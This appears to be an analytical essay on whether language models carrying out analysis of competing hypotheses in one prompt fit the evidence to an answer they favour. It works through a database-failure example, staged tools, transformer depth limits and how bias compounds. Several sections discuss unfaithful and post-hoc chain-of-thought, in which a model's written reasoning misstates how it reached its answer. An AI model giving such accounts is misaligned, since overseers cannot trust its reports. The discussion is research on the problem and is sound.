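# Does single-prompt analysis of competing hypotheses make language models fit evidence to a conclusion they have already reached?

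## How analysis of competing hypotheses works, and how a language model carries it out

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a method for choosing between rival explanations of the same facts. The analyst writes down every reasonable explanation, rates each piece of evidence against all of them, and keeps the explanation that the least evidence contradicts. Richards Heuer set out the method for intelligence analysts in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which collects and updates articles he wrote between 1978 and 1986 for internal use at the US Central Intelligence Agency.

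People now also use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out the method. A model can produce the whole analysis, from the list of explanations to the verdict, in reply to a single prompt. Some practitioners object that a model working this way reaches a conclusion first and then rates the evidence to fit it. Whether they are right depends on what each step requires and how a model carries it out.

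### The eight steps, on a small case

Suppose a database fails at 02:10 and the on-call engineers want to know why. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter on the method in Heuer's book, gives eight steps they could follow.

Analysts first list the hypotheses, ideally in a group of people with different backgrounds, and judge none of them until the list is complete. There is no correct number, though more than seven may be unmanageable. The engineers write down three: a faulty update (H1), a disk failure (H2) and an intrusion (H3). At this stage they must not confuse an unproven hypothesis with a disproved one. Finding no trace of an intruder would be weak grounds for rejecting H3, because a competent intruder hides the traces.

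Next the engineers list the evidence, which for Heuer includes assumptions, logical deductions, and things that should have happened but did not. For each hypothesis, they ask what they would expect to see if it were true. They end up with six items, one of which is the absence of something expected.

The third step is to build a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Each cell holds a rating of consistent (C), inconsistent (I) or neutral (N).

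| Evidence | H1: faulty update | H2: disk failure | H3: intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update installed at 02:00 | C | N | N |
| Disk tests clean | N | I | N |
| Same update harmless on 40 identical machines | I | N | N |
| Unknown administrator login at 01:55 | N | N | C |
| Users locked out | C | C | C |
| No files copied out | N | N | N |
| **Number of I ratings** | **1** | **1** | **0** |

The engineers fill in the matrix row by row, asking how well one item of evidence fits each hypothesis before they move to the next item. Heuer considers this perhaps the most important step, and the one analysts are most likely to misunderstand, because they naturally take one hypothesis and go through the evidence for it.

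Working across the hypotheses also shows an item's diagnostic value, which is how well it separates them. Heuer gives the example of a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Likewise, the locked-out users in this case fit all three hypotheses, so they don't help to choose between them.

An analyst who prefers numbers can estimate for each cell how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The ratio of these probabilities for two hypotheses then measures how well the evidence distinguishes between them. By Bayes' rule, the odds of H1 against H3 after seeing an item E are the prior odds multiplied by P(E | H1) / P(E | H3). Suppose, using invented figures, that the harmless record on 40 machines has a probability of 0.1 if the update is faulty (H1) and 0.9 if an intruder did the damage (H3). The ratio is 1/9, so the item weighs heavily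 against H1. For the locked-out users, the ratio is close to one, so the odds barely change.

In the fourth step the engineers reword, merge or add hypotheses and take out the rows with no diagnostic value, keeping a separate record of what they removed. Here the locked-out users would go, and so would the missing file copying, which is neutral throughout. (The table keeps both because the second of them comes back below.)

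They don't rank the hypotheses until the fifth step, when they read down the columns. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely, so H3 ranks first because no evidence contradicts it. Consistent ratings count for much less, since anyone can list many facts that fit almost any reasonable explanation. Oddly, the unknown login, the item most people would find striking, adds nothing to the count. Heuer calls such a ranking rough, since some evidence matters more than other evidence, and leaves the decision to the analyst.

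In the sixth step, the analyst checks how much the conclusion depends on a few items of evidence. In the example, it depends on two. If the 40 machines turn out to run a different database version, that row no longer counts and H1 ties with H3 at zero. If the disk tests missed an intermittent fault, H2 ties with H3 instead. H3 leads by one rating, so the engineers should check both items before they act on the conclusion.

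They then report how likely each hypothesis is, including the ones they rejected, and explain why they rejected them. Last, they name future observations that would change their minds, such as a second machine failing after the same update. Naming these in advance makes them harder to explain away later.

### The habits that the method is meant to break

According to Heuer, people usually analyse a problem by picking the answer that seems most likely and checking whether the information supports it. If it does, they stop. Decision analysts call this satisficing, which means taking the first satisfactory solution without looking for the best one. An analyst who does this may collect a lot of supporting evidence and never notice that most of it fits the alternatives equally well.

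Other weaknesses make the habit worse. People are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and they give more weight to information that supports a belief than to information that undermines it. Most cannot keep several hypotheses in mind while testing each new fact against all of them. The written matrix reduces how much they must remember, and counting inconsistencies counteracts their preference for supporting evidence. Heuer holds that the procedure makes people more likely to reach the right answer, but only trials can establish whether it does.

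The chapter also concedes that the result still depends on fallible, intuitive judgement. In practice, analysts use that judgement to rate the evidence in each cell of the matrix. The method requires them to fill in every cell but cannot ensure that their ratings are fair.

### How two ratings reverse the result

Suppose a language model does the analysis and already favours H1. It rates the 40 identical machines neutral for H1, with the explanation that the failed machine may have had an unusual setting. It rates the absence of file copying inconsistent with H3, on the grounds that intruders usually steal data. It leaves the other ratings unchanged.

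Two of the 18 cells have changed. The inconsistency counts are now 0, 1 and 1, so the faulty update leads. Both changes were needed to put it ahead. The first alone would have left H1 and H3 tied at zero, and the second alone would have tied all three hypotheses at one.

Neither rating is absurd. One machine in 41 can have an odd configuration, and many intruders do copy files, although one who came to sabotage the database would not need to. The error is in judging the favoured hypothesis leniently and its rival strictly. A reader who checks the cells one at a time could accept them all without noticing this.

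This is evidence fitting, which means rating evidence differently because of which hypothesis is already favoured. A model with no prior leaning might read those two items the same way and arrive at H1 as a result, and the finished matrix would look identical. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to change which hypothesis the model favours, hold the evidence constant, and see whether the ratings change.

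### How a language model produces an analysis

A language model writes its reply in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it reads the prompt and the reply so far, computes a probability for each possible next token, and selects one. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the cycle, so a reply that appears on the screen as one block takes many runs of the model. The probability of a reply x₁, x₂, … xₙ to a prompt p is the product of the terms P(xₜ | p, x₁ … xₜ₋₁).

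A language model's context is all the text it can read when it produces its next token, including the user's request, any documents supplied with it, and whatever the model has written so far. When the model fills in the cell for the 40 machines under H1, the list of hypotheses, the evidence, the cells above, and any earlier remark that the update looks suspicious are all in its context and can affect the rating.

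Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for self-consistency, describes the model as drawing a chain c from the distribution P(c | p), where p is the prompt, and then drawing an answer a from P(a | p, c). Since the answer is conditioned on both the prompt and the chain, it can depend on the prompt directly, and nothing guarantees that it depends on the written steps.

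Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before the visible reply. A reasoning model may work through the whole database case in its hidden chain, and reach a verdict, before it shows the user a list of three hypotheses. The order of the ACH steps in the reply may differ from the order in which the model did them.

### One prompt or several calls

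In single-prompt ACH, the model lists hypotheses, lists or reads the evidence, fills in the matrix and draws a conclusion, all in response to one request. An early published trial, Coulthart, Keller and Young's *What ChatGPT Can and Can't Do for Intelligence* (2023), comes close to this. They gave GPT-4 Heuer's eight steps and asked whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in its war with Ukraine. They added background on events after 2021, when the model's training data ended. GPT-4 wrote three hypotheses, a list of arguments, a matrix, a conclusion (Russia would use the weapons only as a bargaining tool) and a set of milestones to watch. They judged the result to be about what an entry-level analyst might produce as a first draft.

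Engineers use similar prompts under other names. Scott M (2025) published one in *Sharing a Robust Root Cause Analysis (RCA) Prompt* that has a model propose several possible causes of a system failure, test them and write a finished report. The database case could be used in that prompt without changes.

Staged ACH splits the same work into several model calls. Roberts (2025), in *LLM SATs FTW*, presented a tool for cybersecurity analysts in which one call generates the hypotheses, a second set of calls generates evidence for and against each, and a third set does the scoring. The test question was who had planted the XZ backdoor, malicious code hidden in a widely used compression tool. Roberts's tool writes its scores to a spreadsheet, and a person reviews them. According to a wiki's summary of Roberts's companion post, also titled *LLM SATs FTW*, the scores run from −5 to +5, and the reviewer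 can change the scores and add evidence.

*SATs for LLM Agentic Systems*, on the same wiki, has sample prompts for each stage (SATs are structured analytic techniques, such as ACH). The first call instructs the model to list distinct hypotheses without evaluating them. A separate call for each hypothesis then has the model list and rate evidence that would confirm or disconfirm it, and another call turns those ratings into a score.

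This procedure is staged, but it departs from Heuer's in two ways. First, each call takes a single hypothesis and goes through its evidence, so no call compares one item of evidence across all the hypotheses, the step Heuer considers most important. Second, the scale from −5 to +5 gives credit for support, whereas Heuer's ranking mainly counts contradictions. In the small example, scoring the original matrix with +1 for each C and −1 for each I gives H1 one point, H2 none and H3 two. H3 still wins, but H1 now beats H2 only because the update came shortly before the crash. Because of these departures, a staged tool could do better or worse than a single prompt for reasons other than splitting the work into separate calls.

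Designers also differ in how finely they divide the work. In the program that the wiki describes in *ACH-Grounding (suprathermal, GitHub)*, the model rates one cell of the matrix at a time, and ordinary code ranks the hypotheses. In the database case, the model makes 18 separate judgements.

Separate model calls can still share context. A call has access only to the text that the software sends it, but that text can include the output of earlier calls. ACH-Grounding, for example, sends earlier hypotheses and evidence to later calls. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares a single pass with a mode in which the model picks from 12 analytic techniques, including ACH. That mode also passes each intermediate product to the next stage. If an early stage has written that the update is almost certainly to blame, a later call that receives this sentence is in much the same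 position as a model halfway through answering a single prompt.

To keep contexts separate, someone has to decide which text each model call may read. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed this way, although its method is not ACH. The system diagnoses software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Failure reports sometimes include a guess at the cause. The system removes the guess from the description and shows it to only one model-based analyst, which has to look for evidence for and against it. The other analysts run in separate sessions and never receive the guess. Another model then rates the merged hypotheses, and a fixed formula ranks them.

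### Post-hoc, unfaithful and wrong

Discussions of this subject often run three different faults together. Reasoning can be post-hoc, it can be unfaithful, and it can simply be wrong.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls reasoning post-hoc when the model's answer is fixed before the chain of thought begins, and it calls that answer pre-committed. A pre-committed answer may be correct or incorrect. Suppose that an intruder did bring the database down, and that the model had settled on H3 from the login alone before writing anything. It might still fill in the first matrix above exactly as shown, in which case every rating would be sound even though the reasoning was post-hoc.

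*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) defines faithfulness as whether a model's stated reasoning reflects its actual computational process. Suppose the words "probably the update again" in the failure report lead the model to choose H1, but its written reasoning mentions only the timing of the update. That reasoning is unfaithful, even if the update did cause the failure.

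A faithful model can still be wrong. If it misreads 40 machines as 4, decides that so small a sample proves little, and concludes H1 for that reason, its account of its reasoning is accurate but its analysis is poor. A model can also reach a correct answer unfaithfully, as can happen in a common experiment where researchers insert a mistake into a model's reasoning and see what it answers. A model that ignores the mistake and answers correctly does what most users would want. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* points out that it is also being unfaithful, because the answer did not come from the written reasoning.

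Researchers disagree on how post-hoc and unfaithful reasoning relate. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) treats post-hoc reasoning as one source of unfaithfulness, alongside chains whose steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives a reason to treat the two as distinct. A usual sign of post-hoc reasoning is that a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. In the paper's experiments, this happened mostly on questions where the model's initial belief was strong, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely where the belief was weak. A model's faithfulness also varies with the task and the structure of the chain, according to the review of earlier work in *Lie to Me* (2026).

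Evidence fitting is a separate matter because it concerns the ratings. A model can commit to an answer early and still rate every item as it would have otherwise, in which case the early answer does not make the matrix any worse. It can also start with no answer, drift towards H1 while writing about the update, and skew only the later cells. The practitioners' complaint about single-prompt ACH is that the model reaches a conclusion early and also skews its ratings to fit, and these two claims need separate evidence.

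## Where the claim comes from and what it asserts

The complaint about single-prompt analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has a short written history, mostly on one wiki. In *SATs for LLMs*, mattdot describes the wiki as a working project on adapting intelligence-analysis techniques to language models, with both people and AI agents as contributors. On the page *Premature Closure*, the contributors write that with single-prompt ACH the model "generates one hypothesis and forces evidence to fit", whereas staged ACH works. They call the single prompt an anti-pattern, a programming term for a common design that causes trouble, and credit the finding to Roberts.

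Roberts teaches cybersecurity at Utah State University and posted the slides of the talk on 14 May 2025. According to the wiki's *Catalog*, contributors added the companion blog post on 19 May 2026. The contributors cite no other trial of single-prompt ACH, so the claim depends largely on what Roberts tried.

### What Roberts built and reported

Roberts began with the practical problem that structured techniques are hard to learn and teach, work best in teams, and take too long. He then presented three tools that use GPT-4 to do some of the work. One writes questions about a topic (who, what, when and so on), one carries out ACH, and one lists the assumptions in a finished report. The question-writing tool needs only one query, but the ACH tool works in stages. The slides describe these stages as "based on the SAT" (structured analytic technique), so they come from the technique itself.

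The slides don't include a single-prompt run of ACH. Under results and limitations, Roberts wrote only "Well it depends…", and one of the closing points is that experimentation is always better than theory. The wiki's summary of the blog post doesn't include a single-prompt run either.

A separate survey of prompting methods covered the same post on 31 March 2026, seven weeks before the wiki did. Its scorecard, *R0049/2026-03-31/Q001-SRC04* (2026), records a qualitative assessment with no measurement of how well the techniques worked and little discussion of failures. Its entry *R0049/2026-03-31/Q001-SRC04-E01* (2026) lists bias assessment among the things the tools lack. Neither mentions a single-prompt comparison. Roberts may have tried one prompt, disliked the output and moved on, but others can't treat that as evidence without a record of the prompts, the number of runs and the results.

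Roberts did report one problem with splitting up work, in the tool that lists assumptions. The test document, a report on North Korean IT workers, was too long for the model, so Roberts had the model work through it in separate chunks. The model did a good job overall but "often missed things" that depended on evidence elsewhere in the report. Listing assumptions is a different technique from analysis of competing hypotheses, but a call that receives only part of the material can still miss connections to the rest, which a single prompt would have included.

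### How a design became a finding

The wiki's summary of Roberts's post comes closest to the claim in a sentence noting that a single prompt "fails ACH" because later queries must depend on earlier responses. The wiki's contributors wrote that sentence, not Roberts. They quote a remark about terminology in which Roberts describes the tool as sending several separate requests, with the model's earlier responses shaping later requests. The summary doesn't mention a narrative or forcing evidence.

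Those ideas appear on *Premature Closure*, where the contributors say Roberts "empirically confirmed" them. The page's two other evidence entries cover order effects in models' decisions and satisficing among human analysts, and neither is about a model carrying out ACH.

The contributors note that their guidance used to recommend the opposite, presenting ACH as a single prompt covering several hypotheses, and that they changed it after reading Roberts. A working staged tool suggests that staging is feasible, but it is little evidence about how well a single prompt works. A developer might also divide the work to follow the textbook steps, to get output in a fixed format or to let a person inspect each stage.

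The need for later steps to build on earlier ones is not an argument against a single prompt either, because everything the model has already written in a reply stays in its context.

### Several explanations for one failure

The contributors also explain the supposed failure differently across pages, and even within one. On *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* they first say that a single prompt fails because the model must have the hypotheses before it can evaluate evidence, but later warn that generating hypotheses primes the model before it evaluates the evidence. The early hypotheses that the first explanation requires are therefore the cause of the failure in the second. Staged ACH also generates hypotheses first, so if the mere presence of a hypothesis list primes the model, any later call that receives the list has the same problem.

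*SATs for LLM Agentic Systems* attributes the problem to anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first. It says that the first hypothesis the model generates dominates its evaluation. Anchoring is easy to distinguish from a preference the model has for other reasons. In the database case, an experimenter could list the intrusion first in half the runs and the faulty update first in the other half. If the model is anchoring on the list, it should favour each explanation more when it is listed first. If it favours the update because updates often break databases, it should do so in either position.

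*Premature Closure* offers the boldest explanation, that a model commits to a conclusion in its first generated tokens and spends the rest of the reply supporting it. This is plausible in the paper's example, where a model is asked for the most likely explanation and may well begin its reply with "The update". But a reply to an ACH prompt opens with a list of hypotheses, and writing "H1: faulty update" at the top of a list of three does not commit the model to H1. Any commitment must either already exist inside the model at that point or come later, in something the model writes about the evidence.

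On the same page, the contributors ask whether staged ACH keeps several hypotheses under consideration or whether the model commits to one at each step. The question is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with their statement, a few lines away, that staged ACH works.

### Two tools with a similar design

Besides Roberts's work, the contributors cite *ACH-Grounding (suprathermal, GitHub)*, the program that has the model rate one cell at a time. They argue that the design has empirical support because two developers independently arrived at similar versions of it.

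The shared design choice is evidence about what developers find reasonable. Two engineers can make the same choice because they have read the same textbook or share the same intuition, and the argument doesn't use either tool's results. The engineers' reasons also differ. ACH-Grounding's developer, suprathermal, cites papers arguing that models will inevitably make things up on problems with many combinations, and so gives the final calculation to code. A program could do that calculation just as well on a matrix that the model had filled in from a single prompt. The contributors say only that suprathermal's design "implicitly" rejects single-prompt ACH.

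suprathermal does claim that the program resists confirmation bias, on the grounds that it checks every item of evidence against every hypothesis. But a single-prompt matrix with no empty cells does this as well. What the program adds is a separate judgement for each pair, at a price. Its token use grows with the square of the number of hypotheses and evidence items combined, so doubling both roughly quadruples the cost. suprathermal recommends it only for a few hypotheses and a few pieces of evidence. Anyone choosing between the two designs therefore needs to know whether separate judgements are actually fairer.

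Dividing analysis among AI agents doesn't guarantee a good result. In *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, a post on the blog Predictive Defense, Dimyanoglu (2026) describes a weekend project to build a team of intelligence analysts out of AI agents. Like Roberts, Dimyanoglu starts from the difficulty that structured techniques take a very long time and need trained people working in a group. Dimyanoglu's answer to the title's question is "Apparently Not". This doesn't show that a single prompt would have done better, since the model or the instructions could have been at fault.

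### Why Roberts's tool would be a poor test

Even a careful comparison between Roberts's ACH tool and a single prompt would be hard to interpret, because the tool takes one hypothesis at a time and because the model generates the evidence itself after receiving the hypothesis. The evidence therefore depends on the hypothesis from the start, and some of it may be general knowledge or made up, with no connection to the case. ACH-Grounding can generate evidence too, but it also lets the user supply verified items.

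The scoring makes this worse, because the tool adds up support as well as contradictions. Suppose the model produces six mildly supportive items for the faulty update, worth +2 each, and one serious contradiction worth −5. For the intrusion, it produces two supportive items worth +3 each and no contradictions. The totals are 7 and 6, so the faulty update ranks first even though only it has evidence against it. Counting only contradictions would put the intrusion ahead.

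Every score in that example could be fair. The update wins because the model listed more evidence for it, and a model that already favours a hypothesis may well do this. Separate scoring calls would not remove this bias, because it is in the list of evidence, not the ratings. The human reviewer could correct it, but the improvement would then be due to the reviewer.

It is also unclear how separate the scoring calls are. Roberts's slides describe a set of calls that "score each hypothesis based on the evidence". *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* describes a separate query for every pairing of a hypothesis with an item of its evidence. With three hypotheses and six items for each, one scoring call per hypothesis makes seven calls in total (one to list hypotheses, three for evidence and three for scores), while one per pairing makes 22 (one, three and 18). When a single call scores a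 whole list, earlier items can influence the ratings of later ones, which staging is meant to avoid.

### The experiment that the wiki proposes

In May 2026 the wiki's contributors wrote that no study had yet compared ACH with a baseline in language models. Trials with human analysts have had mixed results, and they cannot settle how a model behaves. *SATs for LLM Agentic Systems* also lists the formal measurement of bias reduction as an open question, but marks the need for several calls as "confirmed".

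The contributors propose an experiment to fill the gap, using cases with known outcomes, such as security incidents and engineering failures that investigators have since explained. In one condition, the model answers a free-form question about the most likely explanation. In the other, it lists hypotheses, scores each item of evidence against each hypothesis in separate calls, and ranks the hypotheses. Human raters who don't know which condition produced an answer then judge its accuracy and its handling of the evidence. The contributors particularly want to know whether ACH helps the model find the right explanation when it isn't the obvious one.

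This would be a useful study of whether staged ACH beats asking a plain question, but it has no single-prompt ACH in it. Call the accuracy of the free-form answer A, that of single-prompt ACH S, and that of staged ACH T. The proposed experiment measures T − A, which is the sum of two differences:

T − A = (S − A) + (T − S)

S − A is the effect of using ACH, and T − S is the effect of splitting it into stages. Suppose the free-form question gets 50% of cases right and staged ACH gets 70%. If single-prompt ACH would also have scored 70%, splitting added nothing. If it would have scored 50%, splitting accounts for the whole gain. The proposed experiment would give the same result in both cases.

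The contributors also want to test, before anything else, whether a model reasons differently when it follows a structured technique or merely presents the same conclusion in a more rigorous-looking format. They suggest measuring how similar in meaning the structured and unstructured answers are, and treating high similarity as a sign that only the format changed. But the answers should also be similar when the unstructured one was already right.

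### Four claims in one

None of this makes the claim false. Its main source doesn't establish it, but other research bears on it, and that research is easier to use once the claim is in pieces. It contains four assertions:

1. The model has settled on an answer before it writes any text.
2. Text that the model writes early on commits it to an answer.
3. The model bends the cells of the matrix towards the answer it favours.
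4. Separate calls prevent this.

The phrase "generates a narrative first" could mean that the model settles on an answer before writing anything, or that the text it writes commits it to one. Suppose the model writes, while introducing the hypotheses, that the timing of the update is suspicious, and later concludes that the update was to blame. If it had settled on the update before writing, the remark only reflects that choice, and deleting it should change little. If the remark helped cause the verdict, replacing it with a neutral sentence should change the verdict in at least some runs. Both can be true to a degree, with a weak initial leaning that grows as the model writes. For a reasoning model, "any text" includes the hidden chain of thought, so a verdict reached there counts as one that the writing produced.

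The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If early text causes the slant, a separate call that never receives that text should avoid it. But if the model settles on the update as soon as it reads the case file, the same thing can happen in every call that receives the file, and 18 separate calls may produce 18 ratings with the same slant. Showing each call a single item of evidence would remove some of the cues, but not a general expectation, learned in training, that updates cause most database failures.

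Separate calls might produce better answers simply because each task is shorter, even if the ratings are no less biased. Better answers alone would therefore not prove the fourth assertion.

The word "forces" makes the claim much stronger than "tends to" would, because a tendency is only a difference in rates. Suppose a model with no favourite hypothesis rates the 40 unharmed machines inconsistent with a faulty update in 80 runs out of 100, and a model that favours the update does so in 60. The second model clearly tends to fit the evidence to its favourite, but the prompt doesn't force it to, since it still gives the correct rating in most runs. If the single prompt forced the evidence to fit, the model would keep its favourite whatever the evidence was, and a model that started out favouring the update and ended up blaming an intruder would be a counterexample.

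*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* extends the claim to "any single-prompt ACH implementation", which covers every model and every wording of the prompt. Roberts's tool ran on GPT-4, which is old by late-2026 standards and does not write a long hidden chain of thought before it replies. Experience with it could not support such a general claim, even if Roberts had run the comparison. The weaker claim is more plausible and would still matter in practice, since changing two of the 18 ratings was enough to reverse the result in the database case.

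## What the order of generated text can and cannot determine

Part of the complaint about single-prompt ACH is that a model either settles on an answer before it writes or commits itself to one with its early text. Some of this follows from how models generate text and can be established without an experiment.

### Which text can influence which

Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the reply y. The probability of the whole reply is

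p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The equation alone does not establish causal direction, because a joint probability can be factored in any order. The direction comes from the way a model runs. Each token depends only on the text before it, and no later step changes an earlier token, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) set out formally in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

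An ACH reply to a prompt x contains a matrix M and a conclusion C. If the matrix comes first, the model draws M from p(M | x) and then C from p(C | x, M), so the ratings can affect the conclusion. If the conclusion comes first, the model draws C from p(C | x), so the ratings that follow cannot affect it. They can still affect a revised conclusion written after the matrix.

Asking for the matrix first allows it to influence the verdict but doesn't guarantee that it will. Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that compute a set of internal numbers, called hidden states, at every position in the text. At each step, the model can use the hidden states from all earlier positions. If the hidden states computed over the failure report already encode a leaning towards the faulty update, the model can use that leaning when it rates each cell and when it writes the verdict. The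 matrix and the verdict may therefore both come from that leaning, even though the matrix is written first.

Text can only influence what comes after it, so the two kinds of commitment should produce different patterns in the ratings. The first cell has no ratings before it and the last has 17. If the model's own ratings and remarks push it towards the update, the skew should increase from the first row to the last. A leaning that came from the prompt should skew the first row as much as the last. An experimenter would have to shuffle the rows between runs, because otherwise the skew could increase simply because the later items were more ambiguous.

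### What a model can work out before its first word

A transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The model can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom only by generating it as a token and processing that token in a later pass.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much sequential computation a model can do between one readable token and the next. They count the longest sequence of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, in which each operation needs the result of the one before. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the count is at most 4,490 in the smallest version and 11,662 in the largest. Huge numbers of operations can run in parallel at each of those steps, so a model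 can do a great deal of computation before its first word, but only a limited number of steps in sequence.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turn this limit into a theorem about accuracy. They take a model that writes a chain of thought and replace the chain with text that does not depend on its content, such as filler. For any such model and replacement there are constants d and s for which

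accuracy without the chain ≤ shallowₙ(d, s)

The right-hand side is the best accuracy that any circuit of depth d and size at most nˢ can reach on inputs of length n. If that accuracy is low, the model's accuracy must also be low.

They tested this on a problem equivalent to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a series of rotations. Small transformers that wrote down each intermediate orientation answered every test correctly, up to 128 rotations. With filler in place of those steps, they scored between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing. He and colleagues also trained models to answer without writing anything. Models with two layers kept track of about the first 8 rotations, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110.

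*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses a task closer to incident analysis. The model gets the jumbled links of two chains and a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that contains that point. An engineer does much the same when tracing a failure through a chain of dependent services. Writing out enough steps removes the obstacle. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers gain a clear new ability on sequential problems when the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, but gain little when it grows only with the logarithm of that length.

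A model should be more likely to commit to an answer before reasoning on easy or familiar questions than on questions that need many dependent steps, because it cannot yet have the right answer to those. Researchers can test this prediction by reading the model's internal state before it starts to reason.

### Why the theorem doesn't prevent an early guess

The result of He and colleagues holds for a transformer with a fixed number of layers, run a fixed number of times. The context may grow only polynomially with the input length, and the number of bits in each internal value only logarithmically. The limit matters only for tasks that shallow circuits do badly on, and only once the input is long enough. The result for the two chains also assumes TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, the standard conjecture that, roughly, circuits of constant depth cannot solve everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can.

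Inputs may have to be extremely long before such a limit is proven to apply. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) discusses a related theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu, which applies only when H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)). Here L is the number of layers, H the number of attention heads (parallel units that look up earlier text), d the size of each head, p the number of bits per value and n the input length. For a model with one layer, 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit values, the left side is 65,536, so n must be at least 65,536¹⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ tokens. More layers raise the threshold. Models can still fail at ordinary lengths. He and colleagues gave the rotation problem in words to Qwen3, a family of open models, in sizes from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain of thought, none scored above 3%, even on four rotations. The models did equally badly on versions that shallow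 circuits can solve, so the limit on depth cannot fully explain the failures.

The number of layers is also less fixed than it was. OpenAI reportedly built its Astra model so that part of the network runs in a loop, though its researchers responded that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). Looping a set number of times makes the computation deeper, but He and colleagues' limit still applies until the number of loops grows with the input.

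More importantly, the theorem limits how often a model is right, but a model can still commit to a wrong answer. The transformers that scored 1.7% still named an orientation every time. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, point out that earlier theorems about transformers concern the worst case and reveal little about typical cases. They gave models logic puzzles about choosing dishes to satisfy a group of diners. Most models did well on the easy puzzles but fell to about 10% on the hardest, a drop the paper attributes to a lack of statistical shortcuts. In the database case a shortcut is easy to find. The update went in at 02:00 and the database failed at 02:10, so a model can guess a cause without a chain of dependent steps.

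Small ACH problems may not need many dependent steps. Except where items overlap, the 18 ratings can be made in parallel, and the ranking comes from counting contradictions. He and colleagues found that models could still count without a chain of thought. A model could therefore in principle reach a complete ACH verdict on the database case, fair or skewed, before writing its first word. It would need written steps more if the evidence interacted, for example if an intruder might have tampered with the update and then altered the logs to hide it.

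### How a small shared bias adds up

Suppose the engineers have eight items of evidence that reveal nothing about whether an update or an intruder caused the failure. Each likelihood ratio should be 1, and even odds should stay even. A model that leans slightly towards the update might instead judge each item to have a probability of 0.54 if the update was at fault and 0.40 if an intruder was. The ratio is 1.35, and few people checking one item would object. By Bayes' rule the ratios multiply:

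1.35⁸ ≈ 11.0

The odds are now 11 to 1 in favour of the update, a probability of about 92%, on evidence with no diagnostic value.

Now keep the errors the same size but make them independent, each equally likely to favour either explanation. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each error adds or subtracts ln 1.35, which is about 0.30. The average total is zero, and because the variances of independent errors add up, the standard deviation is

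0.30 × √8 ≈ 0.85

Since e^0.85 is about 2.3, the errors typically shift the odds to about 2.3 to 1 in either direction. The odds would reach 11 to 1 only if all eight errors pointed the same way, which happens in 2 cases out of 256.

More evidence widens the gap between the effects of shared bias and independent errors. With 16 worthless items, shared bias produces a ratio of about 122 to 1, and independent errors produce about 3.3 to 1. An analyst who collects more evidence to be safe can become more confident in the wrong answer.

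The lean may come from a true fact. If updates cause this kind of failure 1.35 times as often as intruders do, the analyst should use that fact once, in the prior odds. A model that lets it influence every rating counts it eight more times. ACH's coarse ratings reduce this effect somewhat, because a slight lean won't turn an obvious contradiction into a neutral rating. But a slight lean can decide a borderline rating, and each contradiction it adds or removes counts in full.

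### Separate calls and separate contexts

A language model carries nothing from one call to the next except the text that the software sends. If a program stops a reply halfway through the matrix and sends the model exactly the same text in a new call, the model computes the same probabilities for the next token as it would have without the interruption. Splitting the work therefore has no effect by itself. Staged tools change the text by adding instructions or dropping earlier remarks, and any benefit in the ratings must come from those changes.

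In a single prompt, the model draws the rating rₖ from p(rₖ | x, r₁ … rₖ₋₁), which also depends on any remarks it has already written. In a separate context, it draws the rating from p(rₖ | xₖ), where xₖ is only the text the software supplies. If xₖ leaves out the earlier ratings and remarks, they cannot influence the rating. But if xₖ includes the whole failure report, the model can form the same preference from it again.

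The error in each logarithmic rating can be written as b + eᵢ, where b is the lean that the report produces every time and eᵢ varies from one rating to the next. Over eight ratings, b adds 8b to the total error, while the varying errors, if independent, add about √8 times the size of one. Separate contexts can keep the varying errors from influencing each other, but they don't change b, and averaging repeated calls wouldn't remove it either.

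Partial separation helps less than one might expect. If the eight errors each have a standard deviation of 0.30 and every pair has correlation ρ, their total has a standard deviation of 0.30 × √(8(1 + 7ρ)). Cutting ρ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the typical error from a factor of 11 to a factor of about 6.

Withholding text also has a drawback, because items of evidence can overlap. The correct probability for two items together is P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁, H), and the second term depends on the first item. If the engineers also have a firewall record of the connection behind the unknown login, the record adds little for anyone who already knows about the login. But in a call that includes only the record, the model may treat it as new evidence of an intruder, and the analysis then counts one fact twice. A designer who isolates the cells has to merge such items beforehand.

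### When the matrix follows a hidden analysis

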